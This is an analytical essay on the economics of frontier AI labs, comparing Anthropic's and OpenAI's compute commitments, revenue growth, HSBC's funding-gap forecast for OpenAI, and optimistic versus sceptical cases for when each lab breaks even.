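The large order has a better average result than the small order alone if the chance of demand arriving on time is above 50%. If short-term computing is available, that chance must be above two-thirds. A lab should want better odds than that, because it may not survive the bad outcome and can't average its results over many attempts.

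These figures help explain why Anthropic would accept high prices for short-term computing. Buying this way reduces its profit on the additional sales but lets it order less computing in advance. But short-term capacity isn't always available. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says that a lab without enough computing has to limit usage, delay new customers or pay more elsewhere. He wanted to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction and what would happen financially if it came late. Late data centres would leave Anthropic without enough computing to serve paying customers, the opposite of the problem caused by late demand.

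Amodei also told Patel that a lab makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it. Anthropic's second quarter of 2026 fits this well, but the third fits less well because the company underestimated demand and still lost money, although a $2.0 billion donation charge contributed to the loss. Underestimating demand is profitable only while the lab can serve most customers with capacity it bought cheaply.

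### HSBC's estimate of OpenAI's funding gap

The best-known independent forecast comes from the bank HSBC. Its analysts concluded in November 2025 that OpenAI still wouldn't be profitable in 2030 and would need another $207 billion by then (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*). They had just added OpenAI's new contracts with Microsoft and Amazon to their model, and neither contract came with new investment.

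HSBC was fairly optimistic about sales. It assumed that 44% of the world's adults would use OpenAI's products by 2030, up from 10% in 2025, and that OpenAI's revenue would exceed $213 billion in 2030. The gap came from the $792 billion it expected OpenAI to spend on cloud computing and AI infrastructure between late 2025 and 2030.

HSBC estimated that OpenAI would gain $194 billion in revenue if 20% of users paid instead of 10%, which would nearly close the gap by itself. OpenAI could also sell more advertising or get more work out of each chip. HSBC thought borrowing might be the hardest option, because Oracle and Meta had already worried investors by raising so much debt for data centres. Even with much better sales, HSBC expected OpenAI to need new capital after 2030.

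OpenAI has since raised $122 billion, in March 2026, which would reduce the funding gap in HSBC's forecast to $85 billion, or to $120 billion if Amazon hasn't paid its conditional $35 billion. OpenAI's July plan projects 64% more revenue in 2030 than HSBC did, and $64 billion more spending on computing over a similar period.

OpenAI would need to find more money under its own plan than under HSBC's model. After the March round, $156–191 billion of the planned $278 billion burn would remain to be funded, minus any cash the company held at the start of 2026. HSBC's figure is lower partly because it is a funding gap, which excludes money the company already has or can draw on. A reasonable updated range for the amount still needed is therefore about $85–190 billion. Even the low end is more than four times the $20 billion that OpenAI was trying to raise in December.

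### The optimistic case

Optimists can point to Anthropic as evidence that a frontier lab can get close to break-even while growing very quickly. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Tully calls this operating leverage, meaning that sales grow faster than costs and margins widen. Anthropic also had positive free cash flow in the first half of 2026 while continuing to train new models.

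Anthropic may not need much more growth to stay profitable. In the year to September 2027, it must pay about $71 billion for computing under signed contracts. At the third quarter's pace, its other costs would add about $22 billion, including share-based pay but not donations. Sales would cover both if they grew by a little over 2% a month from October's run rate of $81 billion. The run rate grew by 4% or 5% a month even in late summer, when growth was slow.

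That estimate leaves out any computing Anthropic buys beyond its existing contracts, and it will probably buy some. But a lab growing fast enough to need extra computing would have extra revenue to pay for it. If Anthropic also replaces its short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity on schedule, it seems more likely than not to make a full-year operating profit in 2027.

For OpenAI, the optimistic argument depends more on how much a better model could increase revenue. Bao reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by about 20% in July 2026, when it released a new model. Quarterly revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters. Most of OpenAI's users pay nothing, so it could also earn a lot more without finding new ones. A company spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

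OpenAI's costs other than research exceeded its revenue in 2025, and its signed contracts limit how quickly it can cut spending. Optimists also argue that a lab could stop its losses by spending less on research, which is therefore only partly true of OpenAI.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics reply that the labs have committed to payments they can make only if they keep growing, and that this growth isn't guaranteed. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, but its largest cloud suppliers can demand payment for years. The company's good results come from a period when sales were growing more than tenfold a year, which no company can sustain for long. A lab that has ordered computing for rapid growth could be in trouble if growth slows, even if its sales are still rising.

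OpenAI's run rate barely changed between September and November and ended 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. He cites people who told The Wall Street Journal that customers hadn't increased their spending, largely because of a poor response to the company's latest model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, links the stall to the same model. New models evidently don't always raise sales, so a plan to break even that depends on the next one is risky.

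The stall makes the 2027 forecast hard to believe. To recognise $105 billion in revenue in 2027 from a starting run rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would need to grow by about 11% every month and finish with a run rate of about $175 billion. If it grew by 5% a month instead, its revenue would be about $70 billion. Judging by its 2025 costs, it would save around $20 billion by serving fewer customers than forecast, but it would still burn about $55 billion, more than in 2026, if it kept to the rest of its spending plan.

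Two months is a short time, and Anthropic's run rate also grew slowly in late summer before jumping in October. But Anthropic was close to breaking even during its slow months, while OpenAI was losing more than $4 billion a month.

Bao reports that OpenAI cut its prices to win business customers from Anthropic and to compete with cheaper open-weight models, and that the cuts increased its need for outside money.

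Outside money is also getting harder to find. At the start of November, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* that OpenAI was falling short of its fundraising goals. A month later, the economics writer Grace Blakeley (2026) argued in *OpenAI's doom loop* that this was the first time the company had struggled to raise money. She blames the amount of capital that AI has already absorbed and doubts about the AI boom. Large technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, and those building data centres borrowed more than $350 billion from bond markets in 2026.

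If investors hold back, a lab has to order less computing capacity. Its next model may then be weaker and its sales lower, which gives investors another reason to hold back. Bao notes that Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data centre business depend on OpenAI's contracts for a considerable part of their expected revenue, so they could suffer too.

The sceptical case is strong against OpenAI's current plan and much weaker against Anthropic, which has enough cash to get through several poor years. But OpenAI could buy less computing power, accept a lower valuation or grow more slowly and still become profitable, though its existing investors would probably lose money.

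### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about how long demand will keep growing. Optimists think most businesses have only started to use AI agents. Sceptics think the fastest growth came from coding and that other work will follow more slowly. Both sides can cite the autumn figures, since Anthropic's run rate rose by about 14% in October while OpenAI's stayed flat. The total market was therefore probably still growing, with more of the new spending going to Anthropic.

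**Falling prices** make rapid revenue growth harder. If prices drop by 30% in a year, customers must use 2.9 times as many tokens for revenue to double. If prices halve, they must use four times as many. Anthropic's customers bought far more as its prices fell slightly in the third quarter, but nobody has seen how they would respond to a much larger cut.

The two sides also disagree about whether research spending will level off. Whether it does may affect OpenAI's break-even date more than sales growth will. The table again applies the formula to OpenAI's 2026 figures.

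| Yearly growth in outlay | Years to break-even if revenue grows 60% a year | Years to break-even if revenue grows 100% a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| 60% | never | 3.7 |

If a lab's revenue grows by 60% a year, it would break even about ten years sooner if its spending grew by 20% a year instead of 50%. With such a slowdown, OpenAI could break even by about 2029 without doubling its revenue every year. Some doubt that it could slow its spending growth that much without losing customers to a lab that kept spending. Neither lab has tried, so there is no direct evidence.

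Finally, they disagree about **access to capital**. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, reports growing concern about whether there is enough capital to pay for every company's AI plans. Anthropic's listing suggests that there is enough for some labs, since investors put more than $100 billion into the company in a falling market. They have been much more reluctant to fund OpenAI. If OpenAI's revenue doubled and its spending grew by 60% every year, it would burn about $170 billion from 2027 to 2029. After using the cash it probably has left, it would still need $95–130 billion from investors or lenders, or about five or six funding rounds the size of the one it was struggling to complete in December.
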